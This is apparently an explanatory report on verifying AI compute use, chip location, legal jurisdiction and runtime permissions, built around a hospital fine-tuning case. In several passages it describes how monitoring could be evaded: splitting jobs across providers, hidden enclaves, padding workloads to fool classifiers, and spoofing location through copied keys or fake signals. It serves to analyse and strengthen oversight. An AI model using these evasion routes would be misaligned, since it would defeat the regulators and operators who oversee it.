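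The companies that rent out the machines could supply one. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examines what these providers could check for a regulator without opening their customers' code or data. The simplest estimate needs only billing records and an assumption about how hard the chips worked:

C = n × p × u × t

Here n is the number of accelerators, p is each one's peak operations per second, u is the fraction of that peak in use, and t is the time in seconds. If the hospital rents eight accelerators for a day, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and uses 40% of that peak, the total is 8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations.

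Setting u to 1 gives an upper limit of about 6.9 × 10²⁰ for any single job on those machines. At that rate, the hospital would need about 14,500 days to reach the EU's threshold. The invoice therefore rules out that the hospital trained such a model from scratch on these machines, but it does not show what the hospital did instead.

A provider could also enforce the requirement for proof. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that providers might withhold very large clusters until the customer proves that it has notified the government of a planned training run. This would be a fairly simple runtime proof, and few customers would need to provide it. But a customer can avoid the requirement by splitting the work among several providers, each of which sees only a small job.

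### Counting operations across accelerators

An invoice lists chips and hours, but it doesn't show whether two jobs contribute to the same model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes hardware that could show this. A "guarantee processor" would monitor each accelerator, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. Whenever one accelerator sent data to another, it would first send a record of the operations that might have contributed to that data.

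A single running total, the obvious way to keep this record, counts some work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The last row below adds a third accelerator, C.

| Step | With a single total | With a separate count for each accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A 2,000; total 2,000 |
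| A sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 | B: 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000; total 3,000 |
| B sends its result back to A | A: 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000; total 3,000 |
| A and B both send results to C, which performs 500 | C: 5,000 + 3,000 + 500 = 8,500 | A 2,000, B 1,000, C 500; total 3,500 |

The right-hand column is correct because each accelerator keeps a list of sources. When a new list arrives, it compares the two counts for each source and keeps the larger:

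Lᵢ ← max(Lᵢ, L′ᵢ)

Here Lᵢ is its own count for source i and L′ᵢ is the count that just arrived. The total is the sum of the list. When B's result returns to A, both lists have 2,000 for A, so nothing is added twice. For a million sources, the list would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data accelerators normally exchange.

The count fails if someone brings in finished work from outside and labels it as ordinary data. The hospital's starting model, for example, arrives as a file, and the operations that produced it took place elsewhere, perhaps years ago. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could vouch for outside data, or that the system could hold it back long enough to make this impractical. Results that leave the system could carry a signed copy of the list, so a starting model trained on such hardware would arrive with its history.

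Gloria Z points out a related gap in ordinary attestation. The software that manages a server can start one protected environment that passes every check and a second that runs something else, and neither can detect the other. If a data centre has 10,000 accelerators that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, 1% of them running hidden work would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days. A regulator who wants to limit computing therefore needs evidence about everything a chip did, but the hospital doesn't need that evidence because the second environment never receives the key to the scans. Attestation is thus much better suited to guarding data than to limiting what people do with chips they own.

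None of this hardware is close to wide use. Petrie and Aarne wanted it in place by 2027, but they estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the others in advanced AI development once a manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when they published, the replacement would be complete between late 2028 and 2033. They therefore favour parts that others could add to existing machines, such as a modified network card. Ansari gives similar estimates for counters inside the chip, with 18 months to four years for development and about four more years for the chips to spread. Ansari also cites an assessment that no functional prototype exists.

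### Telling training from answering queries

A rule might allow a company to run a model but not to train a new one. A provider can often tell the two apart from outside. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, very large training runs keep tens of thousands of accelerators steadily busy, exchange data among them in recognisable patterns, and communicate little with the internet. A classifier trained on records of over 3,000 workloads was 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures.

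That figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because in most of the studies the researchers ran the workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the classifier. Even 95% accuracy may not be enough. If a provider checks 10,000 lawful jobs and misjudges 5% of them, it reports 500 innocent customers to the regulator. A customer who wants to evade the check can add pointless calculations or spread the work out. Ansari finds that nobody has systematically tested accuracy against deliberate evasion.

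The hospital's job would also be hard to classify because it is small. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training, so it lacks the scale that makes large training runs easy to recognise. A signed measurement of the training program would be better evidence of what the hospital is doing than any pattern in its electricity use.

A different approach tries to avoid trusting the chip at all. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) sent puzzles to an accelerator at random moments and timed the answers. In one test, they placed 60 gigabytes of random data in the memory of an H100 and asked for a calculation that has to read it. The answer came back more than 350 milliseconds sooner when the data was still there than when it had moved to the computer's ordinary memory. Running a large language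 model that needed the space pushed part of the data out, which could be detected from the delay.

This is useful evidence that something large has taken over a chip's memory, but it doesn't identify the program or show whether the program is training a model. The test data also fills much of the memory an honest customer is paying for, so the method seems better suited to chips meant to be idle than to the hospital's busy ones. Monfared and colleagues set no formal thresholds, report no rates of false alarms or missed cases, and describe the signals as indicators, not proof.

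### An evaluation passed earlier

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can take too long to do before each job starts, but a runtime check can instead confirm that the model has already passed its tests. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino, 2025) proposes loading the model, the test program and the test questions into a trusted execution environment. The environment runs the tests and signs the result, which goes into a public registry. A user can later verify that the model answering their queries is the one that passed.

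The auditor can test the model without seeing it or showing the developer the questions, which removes two common objections to outside testing. Gloria Z cautions that research on this kind of verification has used small models inside the processor's protected area, and that researchers still need to try it on the largest models and in everyday operation.

The hospital's starting model may have a valid entry in the registry, but fine-tuning changes the model's numbers and therefore its hash. Because each result is linked to a specific hash, the finished model has no entry. This is the right outcome, because further training can change how a model behaves. The evidence covers only the starting model, so someone has to test the new one before the hospital uses it on patients.

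A registry entry is also limited by what the test covered. If the test questions covered only adult scans and the hospital now treats children, the signature will still be valid and the fingerprint will still match, but the entry is not evidence of how well the system reads children's scans.

### Harmless behaviour

No one can currently prove at run time that a model will behave harmlessly. This is partly because of Rice's theorem, which establishes that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some given property. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, and Petrie and Aarne doubt that it matters much for simpler questions, such as which operations a chip performed, because the hardware can record those as they happen.

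The more practical obstacle is that a proof needs a precise claim, such as "This program performed fewer than 10²⁵ operations." "This model will not harm a patient" is not precise enough, because harm depends on the patient, the doctor who reads the result and what happens next.

A machine can show that certain safeguards were present. Gloria Z describes a service in which every query must pass through a safety classifier, and attestation confirms that exactly this arrangement is running. This is worth requiring where the safeguard matters, because operators sometimes switch safeguards off. For the hospital, a comparable safeguard might be a program that withholds the model's opinion on any scan of poor quality. The evidence would show that the program was in place, but only clinical testing could measure how many bad scans it catches.

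### Who vouches for the chip

All of this evidence depends on the chip maker. Gloria Z warns that anyone who holds the manufacturer's keys, or who can certify new ones, could in principle produce valid evidence for any software without having the chip. In the NIST prototype, Intel makes the processor, runs the service that judges the processor's evidence and supplies the software that hands out the key. One of the guide's three authors also works for Intel. The hospital could itself run the separate key management system, which applies its own policy before it releases anything, but the hospital would still rely on Intel's account of what an Intel chip had measured.

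Attackers with physical access to the hardware have defeated some trusted execution environments, and Monfared and colleagues cite practical breaks that cost little.

The operator in Dublin has that access, so the hospital still needs locked cages, guards and a contract. Attestation does protect the hospital well against an administrator who is just curious or who loads the wrong version by mistake.

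Ansari replies that governance hardware can be breakable as long as cheating costs more than complying and leaves traces that an inspector can find. Ansari compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify that countries are not diverting nuclear material. A state may be able to open up one chip in a laboratory, but doing it to thousands would be very expensive and hard to hide. Petrie and Aarne agree that evidence of tampering is enough to verify past use. A promise about future use needs more, such as an enclosure that disables the chip when someone opens it.

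The reply is convincing for limits on computing, because a country that cheats on ten chips out of 100,000 gains almost nothing, and an inspection some months later can still catch a larger scheme. It is much less convincing for patient scans, because one compromised machine can expose the whole archive. An inspector who later finds the broken seal, like an auditor who reads the log, discovers the breach only after the scans have gone. Petrie and Aarne also note that some seals used in nuclear verification have reportedly been compromised.

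### When a signature algorithm fails

Signed evidence can't be trusted once someone can forge the signature. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that tests of their unreleased models had separately exposed flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so better programming won't remove them. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics to withstand future quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

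The statement does not name the algorithms, so few people can tell whether attestation relies on any of them. If the scheme behind the chip's signature failed, an operator could forge evidence that a machine in Dublin was running version 3.2. If the scheme that protects the key in transit failed, anyone who had recorded the exchange could recover the key years later and read any copy of the encrypted scans they had kept.

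Moving to newer algorithms is sensible, but they may also prove weak. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no system in use, but it suggests that a regulator would be unwise to write one algorithm into a rule and assume it will stay secure for the life of the hardware.

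Hardware often lacks crypto-agility, the ability to replace a cryptographic algorithm. Ansari notes that when a chip's built-in cryptography becomes obsolete, the owner may have to replace the chip. New firmware can sometimes add an algorithm, but the chip normally uses the old one to check that the firmware is genuine, so the change has to happen before the old algorithm fails. Petrie and Aarne propose quantum-resistant signatures for updates to their guarantee processor. They would also let the designers require approval from several parties, so that no single party could change the rules.

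The hospital's list of approved values should therefore include the signature algorithms it accepts, each with a review date. If the hospital withdraws an algorithm, a machine that can sign only with that algorithm gets no key, even if its software is sound. The hospital would then have to find other machines or let the job wait, so it should ask which algorithms the chips in Dublin can support before it signs a multi-year contract.

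## Can a machine prove where it is and whose law applies?

A chip in Dublin would sign the same evidence about its software if someone shipped the machine to Virginia. That evidence therefore can't show whether the workload meets the hospital's second condition, that processing stay in the European Economic Area, or its third, that no operator is subject to a barred foreign authority. Some physical methods can check a machine's location. But legal control depends on who owns the operator and which governments can give it orders, and nothing inside the machine records either.

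### Region labels and internet addresses

Cloud companies label each machine they rent out with a region, such as Frankfurt. The deny rule that would have kept the training job out of Virginia relies on these labels, which are good enough for that purpose because the company has no reason to mislabel its own Virginia machines. They are much weaker evidence when the company itself is under suspicion, or when a supplier runs the job on machines whose labels the hospital never sees. Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* that many systems infer a machine's location from configuration records, and that customers often cannot verify it cryptographically.

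An internet address is even weaker evidence of where a machine is. Databases match addresses to places, but an address only determines where the network delivers a message. A proxy in Frankfurt can receive the hospital's scans at a Frankfurt address and forward them to a machine on another continent. The reply comes back through the proxy, so the hospital sees nothing unusual except perhaps a delay.

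### A signed location reading

Krishnan and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase, Intel, Telefonica, Oracle and Aryaka propose replacing labels and addresses with evidence signed by the machine's own hardware. Their design is the Verifiable Geofencing Attestation Profile, or V-GAP. A geofence is a boundary on a map that software enforces. Like Das's proposals, V-GAP is an Internet-Draft with no formal standing, and its March 2026 version expired in September.

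V-GAP checks a program called the workload identity agent, which issues credentials to the workloads on its machine. A workload uses its credential to identify itself to other services, such as the hospital's key server. For a machine in Frankfurt, the steps resemble those of remote attestation, with a location reading added:

1. A management service sends the machine a fresh challenge.
2. The machine takes a location reading, for example from a satellite receiver or a mobile network.
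3. It hashes the reading and bundles the result with the challenge, the time, the fingerprint of the identity agent, and identifiers for the security chip and the sensor.
4. The security chip signs a hash of the whole bundle.
5. A verifier recomputes the hash, checks the signature and decides whether the reading lies inside the permitted zone. If it does, the management service issues the credential. Otherwise the workload gets none.

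Because one signature covers everything, the operator can't combine last month's reading with today's challenge. Each challenge also depends on the record of earlier bundles, so the verifier can detect a skipped check. The credentials are short-lived, and the machine must renew its evidence to keep them, though the draft allows longer-lived ones for sites that lose their connection. When a workload moves to another zone, its credential depends on a new location check in that zone. Machines must mark the bundle as critical, and a gateway must reject any credential with a critical item it can't interpret, so V-GAP fails closed.

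The machine can send its coordinates or a zero-knowledge proof that they lie within the zone. The proof protects operators who don't want to disclose exactly where their machines are, but someone has to draw the zone carefully. Suppose the hospital's engineers define Germany as the rectangle bounded by its extreme latitudes and longitudes. That rectangle also contains Basel, Zurich and Prague. A machine in Basel could then produce a valid proof that it is in "Germany", and the hospital would have no coordinates to reveal the mistake.

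V-GAP makes the large assumption that a separate management system has already ensured the integrity of the location sensor. The signature shows that the chip signed a reading of Frankfurt, and the zero-knowledge proof shows that the reading falls inside the zone. Both would be just as valid if someone had fed the receiver a false signal. Satellite positioning is also a poor fit for data centres because, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the signals are too weak to pass through the walls and are easy to spoof. An operator could mount an antenna on the roof, but the reading would then give the antenna's position, and the server could be somewhere else.

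V-GAP also lets a mobile network operator, which has no obvious reason to lie, sign the reading. However, the operator signs only the location, not the details that identify the server, so the hospital still depends on the software that links the two. The draft is inconsistent about how it ties the sensor to the chip. One formula hashes only the chip's public key, which leaves the sensor out, while a later one adds the sensor's serial number.

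Krishnan and colleagues recommend using several sources where possible and treating all of them as potentially hostile. They note that in cloud data centres, the location claim typically comes from the provider's own statement of its zone or region. A hospital that rents its machines may have only this source, in the form of a signed region label. The signature makes it harder for the provider to deny the claim later, but it adds no evidence that the claim is true.

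### Measuring distance by timing replies

Timing needs no location sensor. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the machine a challenge and times the signed reply. The signal has to travel both ways, so the greatest possible distance is

d = 200 × T ÷ 2 = 100 × T

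where T is the round trip in milliseconds and d is in kilometres. As AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, the calculation gives the machine's maximum distance from the landmark. The machine could be anywhere within a circle of that radius. For a landmark in Frankfurt, the circles look like this:

| Round trip | Maximum distance | What the circle includes |
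|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | Only Germany |
| 3 ms | 300 km | Basel, in Switzerland, and parts of several EU countries |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | London |
| 66 ms | 6,600 km | Northern Virginia |

The hospital's accident in June would be easy to catch, because a machine in northern Virginia needs at least 65 milliseconds to answer a message from Frankfurt, however fast its processor is. Switzerland, which is also outside the EU and the EEA, is much harder to rule out because its nearest point is only about 255 kilometres from Frankfurt. The hospital would have to require a reply within about 2.5 milliseconds. In Dublin, even a limit of one millisecond would be too long, because the border with Northern Ireland is only about 85 kilometres away.

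A second landmark helps, because the machine must lie inside both circles. Suppose a machine answers Frankfurt in 3 milliseconds and a landmark in Hamburg in 6. With the first reply alone, the machine could be in Basel, but the second puts it within 600 kilometres of Hamburg, which rules out all of Switzerland. The circles overlap in parts of several countries, all in the EEA. This is enough for the hospital's condition, but wouldn't be for a rule that the scans stay in Germany.

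These figures assume that the machine answers instantly and that the signal travels through fibre. Microwave links carry signals at close to 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a verifier allowing for them would have to increase the radius of every circle by half. The one-millisecond circle around Frankfurt would then extend just into France.

Processing delay usually matters more. The landmark measures

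T = 2d ÷ 200 + p

where d is now the true distance and p is the time that network equipment and the chip's signature add. Suppose the machine is 20 kilometres from the landmark. The signal needs 0.2 milliseconds, but processing takes another 2.8. The landmark measures 3 milliseconds and can't exclude Basel, even though the machine never left the Frankfurt area.

If the verifier subtracts a standard allowance of 2.8 milliseconds, a dishonest operator who can process the challenge in 0.8 milliseconds can hide 2 milliseconds of travel time, or 200 kilometres of distance. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply is safer, because congestion varies between attempts. Repetition doesn't remove the fixed time for signing, so the designers have to shorten that step or move it outside the timed exchange.

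A machine can always seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but it can seem closer only if another machine answers for it. Suppose an operator puts a small computer next to the Frankfurt landmark to answer for a server in Virginia. If that computer has to forward each challenge to Virginia for a signature, the reply still takes at least 65 milliseconds. The deception works only if the operator has extracted the server's private key and copied it to Frankfurt. Timing, like attestation, therefore depends on the chip keeping its private key secret, and the hospital must send the decryption key for the scans only to the chip that answered.

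If a machine pretends to be farther away than it is, the hospital suffers only a delay, because the machine gets no key. An export regulator has a harder problem, because a slow answer from a chip sold to a buyer in Malaysia could mean that someone has moved the chip to another country or just that the network is busy.

### Tracking exported chips

Most of the work on timing has been for export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers bring them in through other countries. In its 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the think tank IAPS found that timing is much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to spoof, and precise enough to help enforce export rules. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

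The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a more recent and less favourable assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*, in September 2026. It compares methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It favours a central system of timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, over other forms of geolocation, inventory software, and inspections by video or post. Inspectors can also verify locations without signals, but signals cost less and scale better as the number of chips grows.

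CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It expects the system to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that significant shortcomings limit the system's net value and have received too little attention. This seems fair, because a slow reply gives investigators a reason to visit a data centre but doesn't show where the chip went.

CSET also recommends that one body track where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and that a certified third party run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest. The hospital would also benefit from an independent landmark, because if the cloud company both owned the machine and timed its replies, the hospital would again be relying on the company's word.

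The US Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted.

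The text leaves the choice of mechanism to the department. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies (written assurances, not signatures from a chip), and timed location signals. These differ greatly as evidence. A timed signal could test a chip every day, but an assurance is only as reliable as the company that gives it. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, points out that the text calls the inspections "periodic" and doesn't require surprise visits, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them.

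In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a chip makers' group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's recollection of private talks.

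Nvidia's later conduct fits Foster's account. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which customers install, estimates where accelerators are from their operating data and network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia has since announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 accelerators and that Nvidia will also inspect sites in person. It is therefore hard to keep calling such tracking "untested", though nobody has shown how well the software works against owners who try to deceive it, and smugglers are unlikely to install it.

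In early December, the journalist Maggie Eastland reported in *Business Standard* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Her sources said the text had changed little. The bill is not yet law because the defence package still has to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

Even then, the Act would not provide proof at run time. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, quotes an earlier version saying it should not be read as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A diverted chip would keep working while investigators looked for it. The Act also tracks chips, not workloads, so a chip could stay in its approved building in Frankfurt and process anyone's data for any purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives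 the example of an accelerator in Singapore that might be serving an American company's customers in the region or might belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China.

### Orders from another country

The same gap between place and control affects patient data. German and EU law apply to a machine in Frankfurt because it is there. If a US company runs the machine, an American order may also reach the data. The CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, requires a communications or cloud provider subject to US jurisdiction to comply with a valid order for data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is outside the United States. A location check would correctly return Frankfurt both before and after such an order.

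It can be hard to tell which operators US law reaches. If a German subsidiary holds the scans, whether its American parent controls them depends on contracts, the corporate structure and who can log in to the machines. A European company can also come under US jurisdiction if it does enough business in the United States. The hospital's third condition uses only the words "subject to", so a lawyer has to decide what they cover before software can apply the condition.

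Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, although the GDPR's other grounds for transfer remain available. An American order could therefore require a provider to hand over data that European law forbids it to transfer. Proof that the machine is in Frankfurt establishes that the European rule applies, but the provider is still bound by the American order.

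If the hospital holds the keys and the scans are readable only inside a trusted execution environment, an operator ordered to hand over the scans may have only encrypted files to give. In practice, this protection may matter more to patients than the operator's nationality. It still doesn't satisfy the third condition as the hospital wrote it, because the operator remains subject to the foreign authority. The hospital could change the condition to require that no such authority be able to obtain readable scans, which a machine could come much closer to checking.

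### Where the parent company has its headquarters

US export rules include a legal test that ignores where a machine is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, restated the test on May 31 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a "Country Group D:5" country. The group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement dates from November 2023 and applies even if the customer itself is somewhere else.

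Suppose two companies have neighbouring racks in the same Frankfurt building, one with a parent company in Munich and the other with a parent in Shenzhen. Their machines could pass the same location test against the same landmark, but a supplier would need a licence to send advanced chips to the company with the Shenzhen parent.

A new rule extends the test to companies that rent computing power, and has been in force since November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through remote access to data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the listed places. The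 threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million.

This measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 760 of them. The threshold applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, which share resources and balance work as a single system. If a customer with a parent company in Shenzhen rents 300 H100s in each of three linked centres, each centre provides about 4.7 million, well under the limit, but the total of about 14.2 million exceeds it. Someone therefore has to add up what the customer rents across all the centres, because no single machine can report that total.

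The rule also covers chips already in place, so a data centre may need a licence when it starts serving a restricted customer. Centres already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. As Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) observes, a company must now ask who ultimately benefits from the computing and whether an intermediary is buying it for someone else.

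The government's authority to issue this rule is open to argument. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service, and that BIS had supported a bill to change the law. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still revise the rule.

Ownership tests can also change on a fixed date. An earlier rule would extend restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) postpones it until January 10, 2027. An affiliate that passes a check before that date might fail it afterward, even if its owners and machines haven't changed. Software that applies such a rule needs both the current version of the rule and a current list of owners.

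### Evidence about owners and customers

No sensor can measure who owns a company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that, under the November rule, BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether people or companies connected with the listed places directly or indirectly own or control those customers. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. These checks are much like a bank's checks on a new client.

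The evidence for place and for jurisdiction therefore comes from different people and goes wrong in different ways:

| Fact to establish | Possible evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is in the EEA | Timed replies, signed readings, inspections | A copied key, a false sensor reading, a badly drawn zone |
| Who owns the operator | Company registers, signed declarations | A recent sale, a shareholder acting for someone else |
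| Which governments can give the operator orders | Legal opinions, contracts | A new law, a change in who controls the data |
| Who the customer is working for | Identity checks, contracts | A shell company, a reseller |

Contracts can fill some of the gaps, for example by requiring the operator to report any foreign order for the hospital's data. But American courts can forbid a provider from telling its customer about an order, so the operator may not be able to keep that promise.

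A runtime check can still use these facts once a person has established them. The hospital's lawyer could examine the Dublin operator's ownership and sign a statement, valid for three months, that no barred authority can give it orders. The key server would require both a current statement and a timed reply. Software would check the statement's signature and date, and the lawyer would be responsible for its content.

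How long the statement stays valid matters because the operator's ownership can change in the meantime. Suppose the statement runs until December 31, and a company from a barred country buys the Dublin operator on December 10. Unless someone withdraws the statement, the key server will keep releasing the scans for three more weeks to a machine that has correctly proved it is in Dublin. The contract should therefore require the operator to announce a sale before it takes effect, so the hospital can withdraw the statement in time.

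## Do the checks hold when work is spread across many machines, and what do they cost?

Withdrawing the lawyer's statement protects the scans only if the withdrawal reaches every machine that relies on the statement. This is manageable with one key server and one machine in Dublin. With dozens of machines belonging to several companies, a check that one machine passed may not cover the next machine, or the same machine an hour later.

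### One night of the training job

Suppose the job starts in Frankfurt at 8 p.m., after passing every check, and runs through the night.

| Time | Event | Why the 8 p.m. check isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10 p.m. | The scheduler moves half the work to Dublin | The evidence covered only the machines in Frankfurt |
| 11 p.m. | A patient withdraws her consent | Both sites already have her scan |
| 1 a.m. | Frankfurt sends the partly trained model to a second provider, in Vienna, for testing | Vienna can't tell which scans went into the model or whether the hospital allowed the transfer |
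| 2 a.m. | Dublin loses contact with the hospital's permission service | Dublin can't find out whether its permission still holds |

To cover the whole night, a scheme needs complete mediation, so that no machine can reach the scans or send out the model without a check. It must also allow exactly the action it checked, rely on permission that is still valid at that moment, and produce evidence that fits together across all three cities. Several papers from 2026 address parts of this problem. Most of them concern AI agents rather than training jobs, and their tests used the researchers' own prototypes.

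### Closing the other routes

Designers can't monitor every route through a large system, so they try to make the unmonitored routes useless. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a broker with the authority to change a company's cloud systems on behalf of its AI agents. When an agent submits an approved request, the broker checks it again and creates a short-lived credential for that one change. The agent has no lasting credential of its own, so it can't make changes by going around the broker. This works only if the cloud platform rejects every identity that the broker didn't create.

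*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proves a similar result for records: if only one component can make lasting changes, and it must get a signed receipt from the recorder before each one, then every change appears in the record. The result no longer holds if even one password leaks. For the hospital, complete mediation therefore mostly means finding every account that can read the archive, including accounts used by backup tools and forgotten administrator logins, and removing all but one.

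The safeguard that Basin and colleagues generate from a design checks every access within one program, but it doesn't cover a copy of the database that another machine makes overnight.

A gate can also give a wrong answer if it doesn't receive all the rules. In an example from *Beyond Policy Engines*, two authorities must both approve an action. One permits it and the other forbids it, but the software that gathers the rules passes only the permission to the policy engine. The engine returns "allow", which is correct for the rule it received but wrong for the full set. This could happen in Dublin if the local decision point loaded the residency rule but not the consent rule.

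The paper's remedy is a separate, trusted list of required rules, which the gate compares with the rules actually used. The paper also distinguishes "denied" from "unresolved". Both results block the action, but staff who see "unresolved" know to fetch the missing rule rather than abandon the job.

The researchers tested their gate with two existing policy engines in 72 scenarios, which produced 144 records. The gate behaved as expected in 111 records, but it admitted the action in only six of those, so the tests mostly concern refusals. A later review found that the gate could admit an otherwise valid payment request that was missing a required field. The researchers had written a second program to check the gate's answers, but it had the same fault, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the gate is correct.

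### From the check to the release

Time can pass between a check and the action it permits, and engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) distinguishes systems that decide and act in a single indivisible step from those that take two steps, between which something else can happen. Two common tools are in the second group: role-based access control, which grants permissions by job title, and the policy engine Open Policy Agent. Either could correctly approve the release of a patient's scan just before she withdraws her consent, and the scan would still go out.

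*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies how to close the gap. Like the permit in Das's design, its "grant" covers one exact act and works once. The system checks the rules and the evidence again, then uses up the grant in the same step as the act. A grant ends permanently on use, revocation or expiry, whichever comes first.

The test program, which handled simulated money transfers, gave the expected answer for all 34 test inputs and all 15 checks on the life of a grant. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant succeeded. In 100 races between using a grant and revoking it, no transfer went through after the revocation.

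These results are less impressive than they sound, because all the grants were in the memory of one program, which used a lock to handle requests one at a time. Machines in Frankfurt and Dublin share no memory, so they cannot use that kind of lock. The cities are about 1,100 kilometres apart, so news of a withdrawal takes at least five milliseconds to travel between them, and much longer if the network is busy.

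The hospital can avoid this problem by having one component set the order of events. If the key server both records withdrawals and releases keys, it can process each withdrawal either before or after a given release. The server withholds the key if the withdrawal arrives first; otherwise, the hospital has to stop the machine that received the key.

Wu and colleagues leave complete mediation, the truth of the evidence and the honesty of the component that performs the act as assumptions.

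### Which changes should cancel a permission

A permission can also go stale over hours or days. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, give the example of an insurer whose AI agent may approve claims below $5,000. It approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires a senior person's approval. Their controller keeps a list of the facts behind each approval, cancels the permission when one of them changes, and checks again just before the payment. Changing the estimate back to $4,800 doesn't revive the old permission.

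They guarantee that every irreversible action has a current permission when it goes out, on four assumptions:

- Every such action passes through the controller.
- Every relevant change reaches the controller's log before the action that depends on it.
- Nobody alters the log or the stored rules.
- No change can enter the log between the final check and the action.

The second assumption is the hardest for the hospital, because a clinic may take days to enter a withdrawal.

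The researchers replayed 42 cases that they had written themselves. Of the 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, a system that checked only once let 15 through, while their controller let through one, which was valid when it was sent but stopped being valid before it finished. The controller also made more work for people, sending 14 of 43 proposed actions to a human reviewer, compared with five for the simpler system. It held up one of the 15 cases that contained no problem. The comparison favors the controller because the researchers chose to compare it with a system that could not check twice. They acknowledge that any system that rechecks the rules before acting would catch many of the same changes.

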